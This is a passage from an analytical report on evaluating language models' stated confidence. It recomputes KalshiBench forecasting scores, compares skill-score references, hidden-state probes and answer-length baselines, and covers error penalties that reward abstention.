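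Three hundred questions are also too few to be sure that Opus beat the base rate at all. The paper sorts each model's forecasts into ten groups and gives the average forecast and the frequency of "yes" in each. If every forecast is treated as its group's average, the difference between Opus's squared error and the base rate's has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across questions (author's calculation). Dividing by √300 gives a standard error of 0.014, as large as Opus's lead (0.2407 − 0.227 = 0.014).

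### A probability of what?

The result for GPT-5.2-XHigh looks strange. The model gave a number above 50 on 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers were its probabilities of "yes", matching answers would have been "yes" to nearly every question and right about 40% of the time. But its yes-or-no answers were right 65.3% of the time.

The paper doesn't list how often GPT-5.2 answered "yes", but its published figures are enough to calculate the count (author's calculation). The model got 196 questions right and 104 wrong, and its F1 score for "yes" was 0.453. F1 is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by the number of "yes" answers plus the number of "yes" outcomes. With 121 "yes" outcomes, the combination that fits is 69 "yes" answers, 43 of them correct: 2 × 43 / (69 + 121) = 0.453. The errors are then 26 wrong "yes" answers and 78 missed ones, which add up to 104. GPT-5.2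 therefore answered "no" 231 times, and on at least 230 of those it gave a number above 50.

The most likely explanation is that the model was reporting confidence in its own answer, so "no" with a 90 meant 90% sure of "no". The prompt may have encouraged this. The number was supposed to be confidence in "yes", but the instruction to be calibrated described confidence in an answer: someone who is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time.

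Two other figures in the paper fit the same explanation. For the 104 questions where GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90, one table lists an "accuracy" of 33.7%. Another table gives the share of wrong answers above 90% confidence as 27.7%, which would make accuracy 72.3%. The first figure seems to be the frequency of "yes" outcomes under the wrong label, because multiplying each figure in that column by its group's size and adding the results gives 121, the total number of "yes" outcomes. So "yes" outcomes were less common than average where GPT-5.2 gave its highest numbers, as would happen if many of those numbers expressed confidence in "no".

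This remains an inference from summary tables, and the models' full replies would settle it. If it is right, GPT-5.2's Brier score changes a great deal. Write c for the model's confidence in its own answer. The score is then

average of c² − 2 × (average of c, counting wrong answers as zero) + accuracy

The grouped forecasts give an average squared confidence of about 0.662. Average confidence was 80.1% overall and 76.9% on the 34.7% of answers that were wrong, so the average of confidence times correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.801 − 0.347 × 0.769 = 0.534. With 65.3% of answers correct, the Brier score is 0.662 − 2 × 0.534 + 0.653 = 0.247, compared with the 0.433 the paper reports. Using 0.247 raises skill against the event's base rate from −0.80 to 1 − 0.247/0.2407 = −0.03.

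The next table repeats these steps for all five models (author's calculations). Because the other four used the lower half of the scale more often, the calculation assumes each number was meant to agree with the answer beside it, so "no" with a 10 and "no" with a 90 both count as 90% sure of "no". The results could be off by 0.01 or 0.02 because they rely on rounded averages.

| Model | Numbers above 50 | "Yes" answers | Published skill | Re-read, against the event's base rate | Re-read, against own accuracy |
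|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 123 | 109 | 0.057 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 257 | 96 | −0.407 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Kimi-K2 | 222 | 81 | −0.446 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 299 | 69 | −0.799 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 180 | 72 | −0.437 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

The only model with positive published skill is also the only one whose numbers and answers roughly matched. On the second reading, the large gap between Opus and the rest mostly disappears. Three of the five models beat the event's base rate, but given the standard error above, none of the five is clearly better or worse than it. GPT-5.2's score of 0.247 is slightly better than a coin flip's 0.25 and slightly worse than the base rate's 0.2407, so it beats guessing only if the guesser doesn't know that most of these questions resolve "no".

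The published −0.799 is still a fair warning to anyone who asks for a probability of "yes" and takes the number literally, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 could foresee events. The evidence of overconfidence is more reliable. GPT-5.2 was 80.1% confident on average and right 65.3% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for Qwen and 12 for Kimi, the other two models the paper lists as reasoning-enhanced, compared with 9 for DeepSeek and 4 or 5 for Opus. That pattern is consistent with the paper's view of reasoning, but the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways.

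In the last column, which uses the other base rate, only DeepSeek beats that rate, and chance could easily explain the margin. On this evidence, the models' answers were somewhat more accurate than always saying "no", which would have been right 59.7% of the time, but their confidences were little help in identifying which answers were wrong.

### How an informative forecast can lose

The climate scientist Simon Mason argued in 2004 that people can throw away useful forecasts if they take a negative skill score to mean that they might as well use the reference. This is the usual reading, and it appears in EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists. Mason's later textbook chapter, *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, illustrates his argument with ten invented forecasts of whether a season's rainfall will be above the median. Five give an 80% chance, and above-median rain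 follows in three of those cases. The other five give 20%, and it follows in two. Above-median rain is more common after the higher forecasts, but the forecasts are far too confident. They score 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by the base rate of 50%, so their skill score is −0.12.

Splitting the Brier score into calibration gap, resolution and p(1 − p) shows where the loss comes from. Meteorologists call p(1 − p) "uncertainty" and the calibration gap "reliability", although a large value means the forecasts are unreliable. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration gap and resolution are differences between Brier scores. Replacing each of Mason's forecasts with the frequency that followed it turns 80% into 60% and 20% into 40%, and these recalibrated forecasts score 0.24. The original forecasts score 0.28, so they lost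 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04 by being miscalibrated, which is the calibration gap. The base rate scores 0.25, so the recalibrated forecasts improve on it by 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, which is the resolution.

Mason adds a third set of forecasts, which are 60% before every wet season and 40% before every dry one. The scores below are Mason's, and the author calculated the split.

| Forecasts | Calibration gap | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
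|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, overconfident | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 60% and 40%, calibrated | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 60% and 40%, always on the right side | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The first two rows contain the same information about rainfall, yet one scores worse than the base rate and the other scores better. The third row has the best skill score despite having the worst calibration. A single skill score doesn't show whether information about rainfall or calibration produced it.

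Mason therefore recommends measuring discrimination separately. The measure pairs each occasion when the event happened with each occasion when it didn't, and counts how often the forecast was higher for the first, with ties counted as half. Useless forecasts get 50% on average. Mason's overconfident forecasts get 60%, because 9 of the 25 possible pairs are in the right order, 12 are tied and 4 are in the wrong order (author's calculation). The calibrated version also gets 60%, because the measure depends only on the order of the forecasts. On KalshiBench, Opus 4.5 gets about 69%, with tied groups counted as half (author's calculation). This is much clearer evidence that its probabilities contained information than its skill score of 0.057. Its Brier score of 0.227 is the sum of 0.020 for miscalibration, −0.034 for resolution and 0.241 for the uncertainty of the outcomes, so miscalibration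 cancelled more than half of the improvement from resolution.

Resolution isn't enough by itself, as Mason acknowledges. It increases with any difference in frequency between groups, even if rain is more common after a forecast of 20% than after one of 80%. Chance can also raise it. With ten groups and 300 questions, forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would have a resolution of about 9 × 0.2407/300 = 0.007 (author's calculation), about a fifth of Opus's 0.034.

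Another remedy is to change the reference. Mason's 2004 paper proposed one that depends on the forecasts themselves, so that unskilled forecasts would no longer get negative scores on average. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, object that a positive score then no longer implies skill. They also prove that the underlying goal, giving every unskilled forecast the same expected score, is incompatible with a proper scoring rule, at least for scores that average over individual forecasts. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days must do best on average by saying 30%. Someone who says 50% every day knows no less about tomorrow's weather but must score worse on average.

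So skill has no single zero point. Randomly shuffling Mason's ten overconfident forecasts would give an average score of 0.34, and against that reference the originals have a skill of 1 − 0.28/0.34 = 0.18 (author's calculation). Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest that a forecaster should have to beat the best of all unskilled forecasts, which for the Brier score is a constant. Mason's forecasts fail that standard. Mason seems to have accepted part of this argument by 2008, writing in *Understanding forecast verification statistics* that constant and random forecasts all have zero resolution but only the base rate is perfectly calibrated, so different scores are appropriate.

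The remaining disagreement is mostly about who will use the forecasts. A farmer who plants as if "80%" means 80% would be better off with the base rate, but one who knows from a long record of past forecasts that "80%" has meant 60% can correct for this and gain a little. Users of a language model are often like the first farmer, particularly when they ask new kinds of question, because a correction that worked on one set of questions may not work on the next.

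### A perfect ECE for no information

Overconfidence can lower a model's skill score enough to hide the information in its forecasts. ECE has the opposite weakness, since a forecaster that always states the base rate gets a perfect ECE with no resolution. On KalshiBench, a forecaster that said 40% every time would have an ECE close to zero, against 0.120 for Opus, and would look like the best calibrated in the table, but its skill against the base rate would be about zero.

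Gros and Devanbu point out that Platt scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, can cause this "bucket collapse". The method adjusts a model's confidences with a formula whose two parameters, a shift and a stretch, are fitted to past results. When the confidences contain almost no information, the best fit moves them all close to the base rate. ECE then falls to almost zero, although the adjusted confidences are no better at finding errors than the original ones. A skill score reveals the problem by staying near zero, which is why Gros and Devanbu report one beside ECE.

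### The score a forecaster should expect

A forecaster's probabilities also imply an expected score. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and that probability is correct, the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Averaging p(1 − p) over all the forecasts, where p is now each individual forecast, gives the self-expected reference, which is the score the forecaster should get on average if its probabilities are correct. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus's journal, proposes comparing this reference with the actual score.

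For one forecast p of an event whose true probability is q, the expected difference is

actual score − self-expected score = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The difference is zero when the forecast is correct. If the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 70%, the difference is (−0.2) × (−0.8) = 0.16. A positive difference points to overconfidence or to a forecast on the wrong side of 50%. If the forecast is 70% and the true probability is 90%, the difference is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, and the forecaster was underconfident.

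On KalshiBench, Opus 4.5's forecasts imply a score of about 0.174, and GPT-5.2-XHigh's imply about 0.139 (author's calculations from the grouped forecasts). Opus 4.5 actually scored 0.227. GPT-5.2-XHigh scored 0.433 if its numbers referred to "yes", and about 0.247 if they referred to its own answer. Both scores are much worse than its forecasts imply, and the implied score is the same on either reading because p(1 − p) is the same for 90% and 10%.

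This reference partly accounts for difficulty, since a forecaster who knows a question is hard will give a probability near 50% and expect a worse score. But it is easy to game, because a forecaster can say 50% every time without reading the questions, and its expected and actual scores will both be exactly 0.25. A forecaster who always gives the base rate will also get the score it expects. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. In Metaculus Journal's simulations of 1,000 questions, overconfidence and underconfidence mainly changed the expected score, while random noise in the forecasts mainly worsened the actual score. A large gap between the two scores is good evidence that something is wrong with a model's confidence, but a model can have a small gap without any skill.

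### Base rates from hindsight

The 40% in KalshiBench's reference is a hindsight base rate, since it comes from the same 300 questions that the models had to forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that a skill score stays proper if its base rate comes from other data, but that taking the base rate from the scored sample makes it improper, except in the limit of a very large sample.

The hindsight rate beats the long-run rate by π(1 − π)/N on average, where π is the long-run rate and N is the number of independent questions in the sample. If π is 40%, the difference is 0.24/300 = 0.0008 for 300 questions, which is too little to matter. For ten questions it is 0.024, a tenth of the reference score (author's calculation). The full KalshiBench collection, which goes back to 2021 and includes the sample, has a "yes" rate of 42.3%. Using that rate for every question would score 0.2407 + (0.423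 − 0.403)² = 0.2411, and Opus's skill would hardly change.

Taking the rate from past records avoids hindsight, but the records can go out of date. Wilks's *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* found that official US seasonal forecasts had been too cool and too dry, probably because those years were warmer and wetter than 1961–90, the period that defined normal conditions. The forecasts' scores showed very little skill. The mix of questions on a prediction market can change much faster than the climate, because it depends on what people want to bet on that month.

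Hindsight gives a bigger advantage when the evaluator uses many base rates at once. KalshiBench's questions fall into 13 categories. Among categories with at least eight questions, "yes" rates range from 12.5% for financial questions to 60% for questions about companies. A forecaster who knew only each category's rate would score 0.224, slightly better than Opus's 0.227, and Opus's skill would drop from 0.057 to −0.01 (author's calculation). This reference is stronger partly because it reflects real patterns, such as that most questions about whether a particular candidate will win resolve "no". But some of the improvement comes from hindsight. Even if all 13 categories had the same underlying rate, fitting a separate one to each would improve the reference's score by about 12 × 0.24/300 = 0.010, more than half of the 0.017 it actually gained. It would be fairer to calculate each category's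 rate from older questions in the collection and apply it to the new ones.

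## Does confidence track what a model knows or how hard the question is?

A model's confidence can predict whether its answers are correct better than the base rate does, either because the model has some sense of what it knows or only because it recognizes questions that are hard for every model. A skill score against one overall base rate can't tell these apart. In the published comparisons, much of what looks like self-knowledge is recognition of hard questions. Weather forecasters have the same problem when they pool forecasts for places with different climates.

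### Two islands

Suppose it rains on 10% of days on one island and 90% of days on another, and nobody can predict which days. A forecaster who always says "10%" on the dry island and "90%" on the wet one scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on each. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of days from both, the base rate is 50% and the reference score is 0.25, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. Measured against each island's own base rate, the skill is zero (author's calculation).

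Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated a similar pair of islands, where each day's temperature varied at random around a fixed average. Their "forecasts" were random draws from the same distribution, so they contained no information about any particular day. Three standard measures still gave positive skill scores, which rose as the islands' averages moved further apart. The effect also appears in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States, over 25 winters. One common measure gave 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results.

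The size of the illusion follows from the algebra. If pₖ is the base rate in set k and p is the overall base rate, then

p(1 − p) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + average of (pₖ − p)²

For the islands, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The last term measures how much the sets differ. A forecaster who knows only each set's base rate gets a pooled skill of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

The same thing can happen to a language model. The invented Model B in the first section gave 90% confidence to 50 answers and 30% to another 50, was right exactly that often in each group, and had a skill of 0.375. Suppose the first 50 questions came from an easy test and the other 50 from a hard one, so that the model gave the same confidence to every question within a test. Using each test's own base rate as the forecast scores 0.09 on the easy test and 0.21 on the hard one. These average 0.15, the same as Model B's score. Against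 this baseline, the model's skill falls from 0.375 to zero, although none of its answers or confidences have changed (author's calculation).

The measure of discrimination that Mason recommends, which AI researchers call AUROC, doesn't solve the problem either. It measures how often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Model B's AUROC is 0.81 across both tests combined but 0.5 within each test, which is no better than chance (author's calculation).

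Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each set against its own base rate. To get a single number, an evaluator can either average the reference scores and then calculate skill, or calculate skill for each set and average the results. The first method gives more weight to sets with base rates near 50%. Before using any measure, Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecaster who knows only the climatology gets a skill of zero. For a language model, the equivalent is a dummy that always states the model's average accuracy on the topic. If the dummy's skill is above zero, the mix of questions is inflating the score.

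If a model beats the base rate for each topic, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within topics. This is a harder test than beating the overall base rate. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the overall base rate but not the separate rates for each category. A model could still pass the harder test by telling easy questions from hard ones, since a topic such as history contains both.

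### A predictor that reads only the question

A stricter reference is a program that predicts from the question alone, without access to the model, whether the model will answer correctly. If the model's own confidence predicts this better, it must reflect something the program couldn't extract from the question, such as whether this particular model remembers the fact.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built such a predictor by training a classifier on the output of a text encoder to predict when LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. Across six sets of factual questions, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

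Seo and colleagues identify several shortcuts that could explain this. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic alone predicts its errors. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One listed only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers counted as errors. A classifier could learn which topics had incomplete keys.

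They compared this question-only predictor with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, the probe's AUROC was 0.888 and the question-only predictor's was 0.826. When the training and test questions came from different domains, the probe fell to 0.703 and the question-only predictor to 0.576, so the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13 even though its own score was much lower. On questions that needed long answers, the probe's lead instead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

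Seo and colleagues treat the model's lead over a small encoder as a measure of self-awareness. This probably overstates the model's self-awareness, because a small encoder can fail to detect signs of difficulty that a larger model would detect. The model may lead just because it is better at judging how hard a question is from its text.

### Another model's estimate

Using a second large model as the predictor addresses this weakness. If a model predicts its own errors better than an equally capable model predicts them, it probably has information the other lacks.

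Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

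This tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would do as well as either model (author's comparison). Two predictors that do no better than the base rate may tie even if one has better information.

When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. In that version of the test, a model can score below another model because it knows less about the subject, so a lower score is weak evidence that it lacks insight into itself.

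Their other results use AUROC and are more convincing. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, then tested it on answers from a ninth, Phi-3-mini. It reached an AUROC of 0.876. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on Phi-3-mini's graded answers reached 0.853, and Phi-3-mini's untrained confidence reached 0.643. Much of what predicts one model's errors therefore seems to be common to many models.

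Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. In their experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. If two models usually fail together, signs in one model's hidden states that it is about to fail will also predict the other's failure. So if both models' hidden states predict failures equally well, that doesn't show that either model lacks information about itself.

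One study trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. For each model, it compared a probe on that model's own states with probes on the other models' states. On the full tests, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. The study then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own states gave better predictions for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and test, but not for maths questions.

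Ashuach and colleagues report the advantage as how much the model's own probe closes the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect one. This is a skill score with another model as the reference, and it is about 5% for factual questions. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the lead on the trivia test TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 and statistically significant for each of the four models.

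But the probes did badly in absolute terms. Gemma-2-9B's own probe led the best outside probe by 0.034, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. That implies an AUROC of 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The same calculation gives about 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B's own probe, which is no better than chance (author's calculations). On these questions the other model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any information in the other model's states about its own knowledge would mislead a probe predicting whether the target is right. That could account for some of the lead.

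The split between facts and maths makes sense because different models may have stored different facts, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure. The lead on factual questions was also close to zero in the models' early layers and grew in the later ones, which is what we would expect if it came from retrieving stored facts. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these models have some private information about which facts they have stored, but too little to be of much practical use.

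### Answer length

Answer length is the simplest reference baseline, since it only requires counting words. If a method detects wrong answers better than length does, it must be using more than the tendency of wrong answers to run long.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares answer length with several published detectors, using two small models' answers to short factual questions from three collections. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which answers were right. The table gives the average AUROC across the three collections. The skill columns are this report's calculations, (AUROC − length's AUROC) / (1 − length's AUROC). Length here means the average length of ten sampled answers.

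| Method | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Skill against length | AUROC, Mistral-7B | Skill against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.23 | 0.635 | −0.27 |
| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.19 | 0.732 | 0.07 |
| Length-normalized entropy (average improbability of sampled answers) | 0.759 | 0.14 | 0.659 | −0.19 |
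| Eigenscore (how much hidden states differ between samples) | 0.747 | 0.09 | 0.694 | −0.07 |
| Effective rank (how varied the hidden states are) | 0.678 | −0.15 | 0.697 | −0.06 |
| Average answer length | 0.721 | 0 | 0.713 | 0 |

All the detectors beat chance, but only semantic entropy beats average length on both models. Perplexity is the best detector for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Eigenscore may largely measure length indirectly, since its correlation with length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

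The grading method can make length look even more informative. Many earlier studies used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and counted low overlap as an error. Long answers get low overlap even when they are right. For Mistral on one collection, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE grading but 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

A detector that performs worse than answer length may still reflect the model's self-knowledge. A model may ramble because it is unsure, and then length is also a sign of what the model knows, though any reader can see it. The comparison with length is more useful for judging whether a complicated method is worth using.

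*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks and three older open-weight models, with length as a baseline. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak. The ranking of the measures changed substantially between tasks and models, so a detector that beats length on trivia may not beat it on summaries.

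### Hidden states and stated confidence

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026), Xi, Zhang and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with a probe of their hidden states. They gave two reasoning models 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests and sampled ten answers to each question. They trained the probe on about 10,000 graded answers to other TriviaQA questions and applied it to the hidden state just before the final answer.

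The table splits the Brier score for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, into calibration gap, resolution and uncertainty. The skill column is the author's calculation, 1 − Brier/uncertainty. The parts don't add up exactly because confidences vary within each group.

| Test (accuracy) | Source of confidence | Calibration gap | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
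| TriviaQA (73%) | Stated | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 | 0.05 |
| | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 | 0.59 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Stated | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 | −1.20 |
| | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 | 0.51 |
| NQ-open (44%) | Stated | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 | −0.67 |
| | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 | 0.28 |
| SimpleQA Verified (7%) | Stated | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 | −6.94 |
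| | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 | −0.25 |

The probe has a better Brier score than the stated confidence on every test. The probe's training on graded answers explains only part of the difference. When Xi and colleagues used graded TriviaQA answers to recalibrate the stated confidence, its Brier score on that test improved from 0.184 to 0.128. The recalibrated confidence has a skill of about 0.34, still well below the probe's 0.59.

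Xi and colleagues warn that the uncertainty term is comparable only within one model and dataset, because it depends on how many answers are right. On SimpleQA, for example, the probe has its best Brier score on any test, 0.076, but its worst skill. Qwen gets only about 7% of those questions right, so always stating 7% confidence would score about 0.061 and beat the probe. Uncertainty differs slightly even between two rows for the same test, because Qwen didn't always state a usable confidence. On NQ-open, it stated one for only 72% of answers.

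Pooling the four tests would also overstate the probe's skill. Its average Brier score is 0.108, which gives a skill score of 0.54 when the baseline is the pooled accuracy of 37.6%. The skill score falls to 0.38 when the baseline is the average of the four tests' uncertainty terms, and averaging the four tests' skill scores gives 0.28 (author's calculations).

Even within one test, most of the probe's ability comes from telling questions apart. For questions that Qwen answered correctly on only some attempts, Xi and colleagues measured whether the probe gave the correct attempts higher confidence than the incorrect ones. This within-question AUROC completely removes the effect of question difficulty.

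| Test | AUROC across all answers | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 |

Across all four tests, the within-question figure was 0.650. Counting how often each answer came up among the ten attempts did almost as well, at 0.637.

Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly identifies which questions the model knows, which isn't necessarily the same as identifying which questions are hard. A model that can distinguish an obscure date it has memorized from one it hasn't has real self-knowledge, but a within-question test doesn't count this ability. To separate knowledge from difficulty, the researchers would have to test whether a probe on a different model's states predicted Qwen's errors equally well.

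### Whether users should care

A user who wants to know which answers to check may reasonably not care where the confidence comes from, since a question that is hard for every model is a good one to check. Xiao and colleagues' predictor, which learned mostly from other models' mistakes, was more useful than Llama3-70B's own confidence. With the error rate held to 5%, it allowed 30% more coverage (the share of questions answered). Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen to state the probe's confidence. Their best version used the average confidence for each question, ignoring differences between its answers. This reduced the expected calibration error on the three tests outside the training data from 0.542 to 0.099.

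The island example shows the limits of this reply. A forecast that only separates the wet island from the dry one helps a traveller choose which to visit, but it doesn't help someone who lives on the wet island decide which day to hang out the washing. Similarly, a tax adviser who asks a model only hard tax questions gains little from confidence that only separates tax questions from general knowledge questions. A skill score from a broad test would exaggerate how useful the model's confidence is to that adviser.

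The distinction also matters when a user has to choose between answers. With 32 attempts per question on TriviaQA, choosing the attempt with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for taking the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 87.9% of questions, so better selection could have added up to ten points. The same problem arises when deciding whether to pass a question to a second model, because confidence that reflects only shared difficulty can't show which model is more likely to be right.

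Confidence based on recognizing types of question may also fail when the questions change, as the probe's fall from 0.888 to 0.703 on unfamiliar domains suggests. And it gives no warning when a question looks easy but the model has learned the wrong answer. In a multiple-choice experiment, Xi and colleagues found questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average confidence in those answers was 67%.

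## Why compare a model with one that never answers?

A model that never answers is a useful reference because people can always do without a model's answers, so a model that scores lower than this reference has done more harm than good. The result depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the evaluator has to quantify first.

### The price of an error

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

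p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

which is the correctness threshold. With a penalty of 1, answering pays above 50%. With a penalty of 3 it pays above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy, and even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives the net score, which the benchmark AA-Omniscience also uses.

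For a whole test, let c be the model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) and a its accuracy on those questions. Its average score is

c × [a − (1 − a)L] = c × (a − t)/(1 − t)

The fraction on the right is a skill score, with t as the reference and 1 as perfect. A model that answers at least one question therefore beats one that never answers if and only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. Coverage affects the size of the score but can't change its sign.

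Two invented models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 45. The table gives their total points (author's calculation).

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Model A | Model B | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −110 | 5 | 0 |

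Model A is right on 70 of its 90 answers (78%), so it beats never answering at L = 3 but not at L = 9. Model B is right on 50 of its 55 answers (91%) and narrowly beats never answering at L = 9. A has 20 more right answers than B and 15 more wrong ones, so A scores higher than B whenever L is below 20/15, or about 1.33.

A model can score above zero without ever abstaining, so a positive score doesn't show that it abstains when it should. At L = 9, a model that answers every question and gets 95% right earns 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points per question. But if a model is told the penalty, has calibrated confidence and answers only above the threshold, its expected score can't be negative, because every answer it gives has a positive expected value. A model that scores well below zero was therefore either overconfident or didn't act on the penalty.

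### Telling the model the penalty

Most benchmarks count an abstention as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers choose and tune models by such scores. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

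Penalizing errors is an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model that knows the penalty can guess when errors carry none and hold back when they do. Their prompts expressed the penalty as a reward for abstaining, with t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The incentive is the same, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 0 for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and −L for a wrong one, where L = t/(1 − t).

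An open rubric can also encourage guessing. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of factual recall, describes the task to models as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, which amounts to announcing L = 0.

Kalai and colleagues tried their proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed it so that an ideal model would get as many questions right as possible without attempting those it wasn't confident about, but developers often report only accuracy. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to four models, with and without a stated penalty.

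The table shows average points per question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints the informed models' scores at L = 3 and L = 9. The author calculated the uninformed models' scores at those penalties.

| Model | Told the penalty? | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | −0.13 | −1.81 |
| | Yes | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
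| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.83 | −3.47 |
| | Yes | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.92 | −3.74 |
| | Yes | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.53 | −2.33 |
| | Yes | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The calculation works because a model that isn't told the penalty gives the same replies whatever the penalty is. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the guide to the experiment's code, describes the same rescoring. The share of wrong answers is the score at L = 0 minus the score at L = 1, which for Gemini is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28. Gemini therefore scores 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13 at L = 3. Rounding could move the L = 9 figures by up to 0.09.

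The models lost less when they were told the penalty, and GPT-5's losses fell by more than half. They also abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. At both L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four still scored lower than a model that never answers. At L = 9, Gemini must have answered at least 1.50/9 = 17% of the questions wrong, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it was at least 90% likely to be right (author's calculation).

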